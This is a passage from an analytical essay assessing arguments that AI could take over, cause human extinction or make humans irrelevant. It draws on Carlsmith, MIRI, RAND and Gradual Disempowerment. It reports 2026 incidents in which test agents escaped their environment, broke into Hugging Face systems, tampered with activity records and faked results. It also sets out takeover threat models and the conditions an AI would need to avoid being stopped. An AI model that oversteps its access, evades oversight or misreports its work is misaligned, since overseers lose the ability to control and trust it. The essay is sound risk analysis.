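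Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they lose the opportunity to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could then "poison" the development of its successors. Suppose each generation has a 2 percent chance of acquiring a serious flaw that nobody catches and every later generation inherits. The chance of such a flaw would be 18 percent after ten generations and about half after 35. At today's pace, 35 generations might take decades, but in an intelligence explosion they could take a year or two.

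An intelligence explosion could speed up safety research too, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. That speedup would help least where protection depends on physical work. AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one patient at a time.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Problem* objected that MIRI's whole outlook depends on very fast progress. The commenter thought it would be much harder to say whether AI would take over if people had three years to work with nearly human-level systems before those systems became clearly superintelligent. This objection seems right. The four steps could all hold in a slow transition, but a probability above 90 percent is difficult to defend unless people have almost no time to learn from their mistakes.

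### Carlsmith's calculation

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, wrote his report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He split the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying the six gives the probability that all are true. The first column of figures is Carlsmith's. The others show the effect of lowering or raising the first five probabilities by ten points, or of treating the first two premises as certain.

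| Premise | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher | First two certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important work | 65% | 55% | 75% | 100% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
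| Some systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.8%** | **12%** | **9.9%** |

Carlsmith's total was therefore about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. Small disagreements about single premises compound, so ten-point changes to their probabilities move the total by a factor of nearly seven. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, he got totals from about 1 to 40 percent. He said his best guess moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

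The last column matters because progress since 2021 has removed much of the doubt about the first two premises. AI systems now produce original mathematics, and the leading companies are competing to build agents that can plan. Treating both premises as certain nearly doubles Carlsmith's original total, even for someone no more worried than before about how the systems would behave.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build an AI system that would never seek power. But developers may need only a system that doesn't seek power in the situations it actually encounters, and he found it much harder to judge how difficult that would be. He thought ordinary testing would reveal many problems, unless the systems were good at hiding them. He was more pessimistic about the fourth premise, because some developers would be less careful than others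 and might put pressure on the rest to keep up.

Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, filled in his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 percent, which he later revised to about 4. MIRI's figure requires much higher probabilities for the premises, since six of them would have to average about 98 percent to multiply to 90 percent.

Carlsmith's method of multiplying the probabilities of several premises may understate the risk. People hesitate to call anything 98 percent likely, so the total tends to shrink as the number of premises grows. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes Carlsmith for asking what has to go wrong for a catastrophe rather than what has to go right for people to become safe. Soares raised a similar concern. Suppose safety requires four things, each with an 80 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened. The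 chance that all four happen is then 41 percent, which leaves a 59 percent chance of remaining in danger. Someone could find these numbers as reasonable as Carlsmith's.

Carlsmith knew about this problem and restated the argument twice, once with three premises and once in terms of avoiding catastrophe. He got about the same result each time, but he had deliberately kept his probabilities consistent, so the agreement isn't an independent check. He also noted that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises, which makes his total a lower bound.

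Carlsmith was estimating the chance that people permanently lose power to AI in a way that ruins humanity's prospects. People could lose power without dying, so none of these totals is a probability of extinction, and some of his 5 percent counts as human irrelevance under the definitions used here.

### Whether AI would need a drive to survive

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doesn't think intelligence brings a desire for power. In "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to survive and dominate because evolution favored ancestors who did. They argued that AI has no such history, so it would have no such drive unless someone built one in.

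MIRI replies that the argument never relied on a survival instinct. A system with a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off if that would leave the goal unachieved, just as the chess engine Stockfish protects its queen without having any feelings about it. People who try to change the system's goal are an obstacle for the same reason.

The reply answers LeCun's point about instinct, but its strength depends on the AI's goal. A system gains a lot by surviving if it has to manage a company's investments for ten years, but almost nothing if it only has to translate one page. The disagreement is therefore about whether useful AI must have long-term goals, and whether developers could make accepting a shutdown part of the goal. MIRI thinks companies' demand for long projects pushes AI development toward dangerous, long-term goals.

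### Whether useful power is power that AI would seek

Philosophers have also criticized the third step. Thorstad separates three claims that supporters often treat as one. The first is that power would help AI systems achieve many different goals. The second is that many systems would therefore seek power. The third, which the argument needs, is that they would seek so much power that gaining it would permanently disempower humanity.

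Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system might likewise find power useful and still refuse to harm people to get it. Slight misalignment isn't enough to make a system dangerous either. A system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would have an unintended goal, but nobody would need to fear it.

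He also doubts that advanced systems would make crude mistakes like the tomato agent's. Russell imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumors to test more drugs. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused, on the grounds that its aim would be to reduce suffering.

The bank robbery example shows that the third step is incomplete, because power can be useful to a system that isn't willing to do whatever it takes to get it. But Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because of his other values, so the argument still depends on the second step. The question there is whether training gives AI systems similar values, and makes those values strong enough to hold when the systems could gain a great deal of power. GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence on this point, because a system can give the answer people want to hear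 without behaving accordingly.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the claim mathematically. He considers an agent that always chooses whatever best serves its goals, and whose goals are random, with no outcome favored in advance. Such an agent is more likely to choose a path that leaves it more options. Suppose one door leads to a choice between two outcomes and another leads to a single, different outcome. The agent will choose the first door two times out of three, because that is how often its favorite outcome is behind it. If the first door led to 99 outcomes, the agent would choose it 99 times out of 100.

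But if each door leads to two outcomes, neither offers more power in this sense, so the idea doesn't predict which one the agent will choose. Tarsney proves that agents can often face choices like this, where their options can't be ranked by power without knowing what they want. He concludes that the idea contains "at least an element of truth" but may be of limited use for prediction. It is more useful for predicting what an agent will do if it has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which is the case that worries MIRI.

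The argument's weak point is its assumption that an AI's goals are random. Developers train AI systems to be useful to people and discard the ones that obviously aren't. Tarsney's result describes a tendency that training has to overcome, and he says he isn't sure how hard that will be.

### The leap from harm to extinction

Even if an AI system sought power and caused great damage, it might not kill everyone. Carlsmith's trillion dollars of damage equals about six Hurricane Katrinas, and he gave only a 40 percent chance that damage on that scale would grow into the loss of all human power. Extinction would go further than that loss. Carlsmith notes that a system could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. Developers might also remove its willingness to hurt people directly but fail to remove its other ways of seeking power.

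Some economists' reasoning suggests that AI would have a reason to keep people alive. By the principle of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone worse. MIRI replies that this fails when the stronger side can gain more by taking over than by trading. Once people had cars, they stopped trading food and shelter for horses' work, and many of the surplus horses were slaughtered for glue.

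But millions of horses are alive because people are fond of them, so the comparison supports a collapse in numbers better than it supports extinction. It also shows that the last step, human extinction, depends on whether the AI cares about people at all. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a system that could build throughout the solar system would give up very little by leaving the planet alone. Even slight concern for people might be enough for it to do that, but without any, it would have no more reason to spare them than builders have to spare the crabgrass on a construction site.

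MIRI expects a superhuman AI to be completely indifferent to people because so few of the goals it might have are compatible with human survival. This argument would be persuasive if training picked goals at random, but systems that learn from a vast amount of human writing could end up with a distorted version of human concerns. Such systems might leave people alive in a world they wouldn't have chosen. Nobody knows how to measure whether indifference or distorted concern is more likely, so it is much less certain that a takeover would lead to extinction than MIRI's slogan, "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", suggests.

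### What AI systems did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI describes this as an unintended byproduct of the agents' attempts to solve the tests. If so, it fits the third step quite closely, because the agents took access they hadn't been granted to help with a narrow task, though nobody had given them a desire for power. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions.

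OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test, and says that the protections on its public products would have flagged the behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get. The word "warning" fits because OpenAI detected the agents and people could still respond. For the same reason, the incident provides little evidence about the fourth step, and an aim that ends with a test is very different from a lasting plan to displace humanity.

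Later that month, agents in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took what AISI's *Incident Report* calls sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that the agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

In October AISI published a further investigation into why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had acted this way, and classified the behavior as an alignment failure. The test conditions were deliberately permissive, with some safety filters off, so the incident doesn't show how often such behavior would occur in ordinary use. Still, both incidents are better evidence than Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o, in which he only asked the model what it would do, because they show what models did when they had a task to finish.

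METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers worked against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. We can't calculate a rate from that count without knowing how many tasks the agents completed properly, but it shows that unintended behavior survives the training methods companies use now.

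One possible explanation is that training teaches systems to seek reward. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident describes reward hacking as a common problem in training and evaluations. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites an experiment in which the language models trained to maximize their game score took the most power-seeking actions. But a game may reward power more than ordinary work does.

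If training does teach systems to pursue the score at the expense of what their developers wanted, that would support the second step. But pursuing a high score falls well short of trying to take over. While people control the grading, a system pursuing a high score mostly has to do good work or cheat in ways they might catch. In the larger argument, the danger begins when the system can take control of the grading and has reason to stop anyone from taking it back.

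## Whether AI could kill every human being

An AI system with the goal of killing everyone might still be unable to do it. Whether it could succeed would depend on how vulnerable people are, which researchers can study without knowing what goals AI systems would have.

### How far catastrophe is from extinction

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population. Epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas killed about 90 percent of the Indigenous population. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) also cites an estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine caused by smoke blocking sunlight, though other modelers expect less smoke and fewer deaths. Even a 90 percent death rate worldwide would leave hundreds of millions of people alive.

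| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8.3 billion |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 million |
| 99% | 83 million |
| 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 |

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, wrote in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If he is right, killing 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave over a hundred times as many people as recovery requires. The last survivors would also be the hardest to reach, because they would be living in remote places or hiding.

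Having enough survivors wouldn't guarantee recovery, though. A few thousand people scattered in single families might never find one another, and the people of Flinders Island died out after the sea cut them off. A catastrophe could also leave survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) therefore counts whether people can still recover among the factors that decide how bad an AI disaster would be.

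### The RAND study

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They took three threats that people already worry about and asked whether AI could use them to kill everyone, not whether it would try.

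Vermeer's team first considered nuclear war. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

They were less sure about engineered disease. In the report, they couldn't determine whether it was a likely extinction risk, but they couldn't rule it out. Vermeer's article goes a little further and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, so an AI would have to find and kill the people the disease had missed.

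The third threat was deliberate heating of the planet with industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. Speeding up ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move toward the poles, but enough of these gases would leave nowhere habitable. Vermeer and his colleagues called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but said it was unclear how AI might be instrumental in it, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

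In all three scenarios, they concluded, an AI could succeed only if it had:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over key physical systems, such as weapons or factories;
3. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it;
4. the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped.

The attempt would fail if any one of these requirements were missing, so they also serve as warning signs. Some are partly present. Vermeer notes that developers are building more autonomous systems and have already observed a capacity for deception. In July, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of what they had done. But Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding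 their actions and resisting shutdown.

The third requirement is probably the furthest from being met and the easiest for outsiders to monitor. AI depends on people who run power stations, repair data centers and make chips. If a pandemic killed those people, the AI would soon stop working. A good warning sign would be a complete chain of mines, power plants and factories that could run and repair itself for a year without human labor. An AI could do terrible damage before then, but it would probably destroy itself as well.

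Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development over such an uncertain danger because people would lose the benefits of AI. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on heat-trapping chemicals, better pandemic surveillance, and more AI safety research. Most of these would be worth doing even if AI posed no threat of extinction.

It is easy to read too much into the study, either for or against the possibility of extinction. Failing to find a certain route to extinction in three cases can't show that none exists. But the team's hypothesis was about a *conclusive* threat, and it is much easier to describe a way for humanity to die out than to show that an AI could bring it about. Vermeer's team also noted that an attacker might combine the three threats, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

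### Means that nobody has listed

MIRI expects a superintelligence to beat humanity through better technology, as a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century. An eleventh-century general who listed every way to lose a war would have left out aircraft. By the same reasoning, people could prepare for a hundred kinds of attack and miss the one a superintelligence used. MIRI adds that an AI could prepare several attempts at once and would need only one to work.

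This is a fair reply to anyone who treats RAND's three cases as a complete list. All three threats existed before modern AI. But the argument from unlisted means has the weakness Pigliucci found in Chalmers's defeaters. If every method people examine falls short, a supporter can always say the AI would use another. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that people who warn of extinction name the hazard only as "AI", which is too imprecise to estimate the risk.

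If an AI tried ten independent methods of killing everyone, each with a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be about 40 percent. The chance would be lower if the same obstacle, such as communities in hiding, could defeat all of them. A failed first attempt would also warn people to prepare for others.

Supporters can make the claim testable by predicting what would come before an attack. If MIRI is right, AI that is far better than people at science should develop new physical technologies very quickly and with far fewer experiments. Researchers could give AI systems and human teams the same engineering problems and count how many experiments each needed. If AI systems kept improving at theory but still needed almost as many experiments as people, that would count against MIRI's view. The LabBench study found that today's agents rarely choose the right next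 step in laboratory biology. This fits the skeptical view for now, but it is weak evidence about much more capable systems.

### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, makes a different objection, that conquerors seldom begin by killing everyone. When the German air force bombed Rotterdam in 1940, it killed about 1,150 people in a country of nine million, or roughly one in 8,000, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control in this way could then kill people by any means and over any length of time.

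A reader objected that the Observatory should have given a concrete example of a method, and that taking control of the world wouldn't make nuclear weapons deadlier. The point about weapons is correct, but control would remove some of the obstacles that RAND relied on. An AI in charge wouldn't need to hide what its factories made, and it could search for isolated communities for centuries.

The Dutch example also shows that who is killed depends heavily on the aims of whoever is in control. The occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, while most other inhabitants survived the war. So the Observatory is right that power over a population makes mass murder much easier, but an AI in control would still need a reason to kill everybody. RAND's study is therefore stronger evidence against a sudden extermination by an AI that starts with little power than against a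 slow one by an AI that already rules.

### Extinction as a side effect

Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, but many people who expect extinction imagine something like an accident. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage Sam Altman wrote years ago, which says that a machine intelligence probably wouldn't care about us either way, but might wipe us out while pursuing some other goal that used our resources. In that case, the first of RAND's four requirements would not apply. Machines could take the land, water or sunlight that people need, or give off so much heat that people couldn't live here.

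Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam calculated in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) that a planet like Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by about 1 percent a year. MIRI thinks self-replicating machines could generate enough heat to make Earth uninhabitable "within a few months".

A rough calculation shows what MIRI's figure requires. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. The temperature at which a planet sheds its heat rises with the fourth root of the total, so the warming from machines that used far more energy would be:

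| Doublings of today's energy use | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Approximate warming |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.4 °C |
| 8 | 4% | 3 °C |
| 10 | 17% | 12 °C |
| 11 | 34% | 22 °C |

These figures leave out feedbacks such as extra water vapor, which would add to the warming, and the oceans, which would delay it. A rise of 20 degrees would make most of the world uninhabitable through heat stress, as Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) note in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. That rise would take about eleven doublings of energy use, or about 770 years at 1 percent growth, which agrees with Balbi and Lingam. To cause it in six months, the machine economy would have to double every 17 days, starting when it already used as much energy as all of humanity does now.

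Land could run out sooner. If solar panels produce 30 watts per square meter, averaged over day and night, supplying 20 trillion watts takes a little under half a percent of the world's land. After eight doublings of that supply, the panels would need more land than exists, and they would have displaced all farms long before then.

Nothing in physics rules out such growth. Duckweed can double in a few days, but it needs only a pond, while a machine economy also has to copy its mines, chip factories and power plants. The side-effect argument therefore predicts that the time automated industry takes to double will fall from years to weeks, which people could measure well in advance. If robot factories kept taking a year or more to double, even with very capable AI running them, industrial growth could not cause extinction within months. People would have about eleven years of warning, although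 its heat would cause only about 3 degrees of warming in the first eight.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt lists industrial expansion among three main reasons people might die after a takeover. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin replies that people would fight back, so they are unlikely to die passively as industry spreads around them unless they had lost all their power almost at once. Levin therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, with little in between. This seems right if the expansion is slow. People would stop the machines when farmland began to disappear unless they had already been defeated, and the deaths would then result from that defeat.

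An AI would give up little energy by sparing people, since Earth gets so small a share of the Sun's light, but it would also lose time. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year, but still thought that a takeover had about an even chance of killing billions. A month might matter a lot to an AI that was racing a rival or that cared nothing for people. Extinction as a side effect is therefore physically possible, but it requires both very fast industrial growth and machines that won't accept even a small delay.

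### How the danger compares with nature

The risk from nature gives a scale for judging these claims. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors estimated its upper limit from the length of time humanity has already survived. If the chance of extinction is μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is

e^(−μt)

Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual chance of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At an annual rate of 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, has lasted about two million years, and that longer record sets a lower upper limit on the extinction rate.

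| Record of survival | Chance of surviving so long at this rate | Limit per year | Limit per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
| 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% |
| 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.011% |

Only survivors can make this calculation, which could bias the result. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias and found that, in the simplest one, correcting for it less than doubles the limits. If the natural risk of extinction had been very high, a species that survived long enough to study its past would usually have developed science quickly, so its history would be short. The limits fail if an intelligent species always needs nearly 200,000 years to develop science, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that implausible. The limits also fit the fossil record of other mammals,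 and *Homo erectus* survived for more than 1.7 million years.

The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report researcher Seth Baum's caution that modern civilization may be fragile in ways that early humans were not, so an old danger could now do more harm. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026) reports a safety researcher's estimate for the next ten years. A 10 percent chance over a decade is about 1 percent a year, some 900 times the middle limit in the table. Two million years without AI are no evidence about how people would fare against it, so the survival record neither supports nor refutes that estimate.

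The risk from AI would have to be very small before nature became the greater worry. If someone who thinks Vermeer is mostly right puts the chance that AI kills everyone this century at only one in a thousand, that is still about nine times the strictest upper limit on the combined risk from asteroids, volcanoes and natural plagues.

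## The case that humans would become irrelevant

Human extinction would require a cause that reaches everyone, even in remote places, but people could lose their influence without any attack, through decisions that each look sensible. For example, a company might replace some of its staff with cheaper AI, and a ministry might let an AI system draft its regulations because the drafts are better. No single decision would take power away from humanity, but enough of them might leave people with little.

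Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the fullest case that humans could become irrelevant. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because these systems couldn't run without people. People steer them deliberately when they vote or boycott a company, but also without trying, because they are needed. A government that needs educated workers and healthy soldiers has a reason to build schools and hospitals even if its leaders don't care about its citizens. If machines do the work and the fighting, that reason disappears. People may underestimate how much they depend on being needed, because they always have been.

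The argument requires AI that can replace people in nearly every role at lower cost, and enough competition that anyone who keeps people on for their own sake loses out. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion or a misaligned AI, and humans could become irrelevant even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

### An economy that no longer needs workers

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and most consumers earn their money by working. Companies therefore have to respond to what people want. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this could change. In the milder one, people live well on dividends or government payments, but their share of spending shrinks until most of the economy is devoted to building computers for purposes that no person chose. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford food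 even though the economy is booming.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen to pay. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, assumes that AI can do every kind of valuable work if it has enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality probably isn't. Machines eventually do at least part of all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people would otherwise hold back growth. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

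Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute needed to do everything people do, and A is what one unit of compute produces. Total wages are A × H and total output is A × (Q + H), so labor's share of income is H/(Q + H).

Suppose H is 100 and each unit of compute produces $1 billion a year:

| Units of compute | Output ($ billion) | Total wages ($ billion) | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
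| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 300 | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Wages don't fall, but all the growth goes to whoever owns the compute. If half of all workers quit when there were 100 units of compute, output would fall by a quarter. With 9,900 units, it would fall by half a percent. This is close to the sign of irrelevance described earlier, that everyone could stop working for a month and the supply of goods would barely change.

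Restrepo's own figures suggest that the world is still some way from this. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second, citing a 2023 estimate, and the capacity needed to copy one person's work at between 10^15 and 10^18. Matching 8.3 billion people would take between 8,000 and 8 million times as much compute. If compute kept doubling every seven months, it would reach that level in the 2030s, and labor's share would then be about half. The comparison is crude, because AI may need much more or much less compute than a brain for the same job. Hardware growth also probably can't continue at that pace.

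Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to, and come out ahead. But the proof covers only the total, so translators could lose their livelihoods while nurses gained. The proof also fails if the zone needs something scarce, such as farmland, and has to bid for it against the AI economy. Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of such resources. In the harsher outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI doesn't expand it fast enough.

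Another assumption is that enough compute can make up for any missing human touch. Restrepo asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if the alternative was a tireless team of superhuman ones. Perhaps not, but people sometimes pay specifically for a human. Audiences still follow human chess champions, for example, although programs have been better than every human for decades. The cost of compute doesn't limit what people can earn from such work, but it's hard to see how everyone could make a living this way.

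### Horses and comparative advantage

In the 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that machines might do to workers what tractors did to farm horses, which became less important and then unnecessary. The new machines created many jobs, but horses could not do them, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the early twentieth century to about 3 million by 1960.

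Automation has left people better off so far because machines took over narrow tasks and left the harder ones to humans. In "Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh ask what happens if machines keep moving up to harder tasks. If task complexity has no limit and enough tasks are very complex, people always have work and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. Kulveit and colleagues draw a simplified path from this work in which wages rise for a long time and collapse shortly before full automation, so rising wages today are poor evidence that workers are safe.

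This is compatible with Restrepo's proof. The minimum in his proof is what people would earn in an economy where computers do no work. Wages could rise far above that level while human labor was scarce, then fall back towards it.

The usual reply to the horse comparison is comparative advantage. Benzell and Fradkin explain in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* that even a superintelligence has better and worse uses for its time. Suppose an hour on a machine is worth $500 if an AI uses it to design drugs, and in the same hour the AI could do as much bookkeeping as 50 people. The machine's owner would gain by leaving the books to people, as long as each person cost less than $10 an hour.

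Comparative advantage guarantees that human work is worth something, but not that it is worth enough to live on. A horse could still pull a plow in 1960, but its work was usually worth less than the cost of its feed and stable. Restrepo adds that a large enough trading partner produces some of everything, and its costs set prices for both sides.

The comparison is weakest where it ignores politics. Horses never owned the farm, and they couldn't vote against tractors.

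### Votes, taxes and strikes

A strike works because the employer loses output. In the last row of the table, a strike by every worker in the country would reduce output by 1 percent, and employers could make up the loss by buying slightly more compute.

Taxes give people a less obvious kind of power, because a government that depends on its citizens' earnings has to keep them productive and fairly cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-funded government with rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue. Rentier states can tax people lightly and buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and their citizens tend to take less part in politics. But Norway has been rich in oil for half a century and is still a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that revenue from sources other than taxpayers lets a government ignore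 its people but doesn't force it to. Countries that are already democratic when AI revenue arrives would have the same advantage. However, Norway has always needed Norwegians as soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and AI might remove that need too.

An election has force only if the losers leave office and officials carry out the winners' decisions, which ultimately depends on what armed people will do. The hard-liners' coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Automated forces would not refuse such an order unless somebody had designed them to. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could reduce how much human cooperation someone needs to seize power.

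Votes could also lose their effect under an honest government. If AI systems draft laws, advise ministers on what existing laws mean and run the agencies that apply them, an election might replace the ministers and change little else. Citizens might need an AI system to find out which rules apply to them.

Still, governments already protect many people they don't need, such as pensioners and people too ill to work, which is evidence that people can keep their rights without being useful. But those people live among relatives and fellow voters whom the state does need, and nobody knows how well their rights would be protected if the state needed no one.

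### How culture could change, and how the systems interact

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a set of ideas and habits that survive only as long as people keep them. An ideology that ruined its followers usually died out with them, which limited the damage. If AI systems can write, spread and act on ideas, an idea could keep spreading while harming every person it affected.

Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. After a few lines of prompting, even other companies' models could adopt the same character. Developers now usually prevent this in their products, so people kept control in that case.

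People might not feel a milder loss. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures have little influence in the countries around them. Human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position. This part of the argument is the hardest to test because culture shapes what people want. Someone who grows up preferring AI friends may feel that nothing is missing.

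People could also lose influence while they still had jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If these teams win because they are faster, and their human members mostly pass on what the AI produces, human values could stop influencing the work with no change in employment figures.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can do harm by influencing the governments expected to restrain them and the public opinion expected to restrain both. The tobacco industry used its profits for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same, and higher profits would pay for more lobbying.

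Protecting people from economic harm could still weaken them politically. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone a generous income. Citizens who used to fund the government would then depend on its payments, which would give it leverage over them. Voters could demand more direct control over the government in return. That would help only if they still formed their own opinions, and by then AI systems might be shaping those opinions by supplying most of their news and much of their company.

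The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured how strong any of these links are. They could also work in people's favor, since workers who fear for their jobs can vote for restrictions while their votes still count. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual accounts assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption is doubtful because AI companies need paying customers and permission to build data centers, and mass unemployment might make both harder to get.

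### Whether law and ownership could outlast economic need

People don't have to be useful to own property. A retired person can own shares, and courts will protect that ownership. If citizens owned the compute, they could receive nearly all the income in Restrepo's model without working, and they could direct the companies by voting their shares. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns.

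One objection is that ownership loses its power when new wealth grows much faster than old wealth. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a very strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. If a family's investments grow by 5 percent a year while total wealth grows by 20 percent, after thirty years the family is more than four times as rich, but its share of total wealth has fallen by 98 percent.

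The aristocracy is also an example of how long legal protections can last. Most hereditary lords kept their seats in Parliament until 1999, more than two centuries after the industrial revolution began. Aristocrats lost their dominance, but they had time to adapt, and many families still own their land. Most people would find a similar outcome tolerable. However, the aristocrats lost out to other people who lived under the same laws, and the change took generations.

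Ownership also depends on enforcement. If AI systems enforced property rights and reliably obeyed the courts, property might be safer than it is under human officials who take bribes. If they obeyed whoever controlled them, everyone else's property would depend on that person's goodwill. Law and ownership can therefore survive after people are no longer economically necessary, but only if people keep control of the systems that enforce them.

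### What the labor market shows

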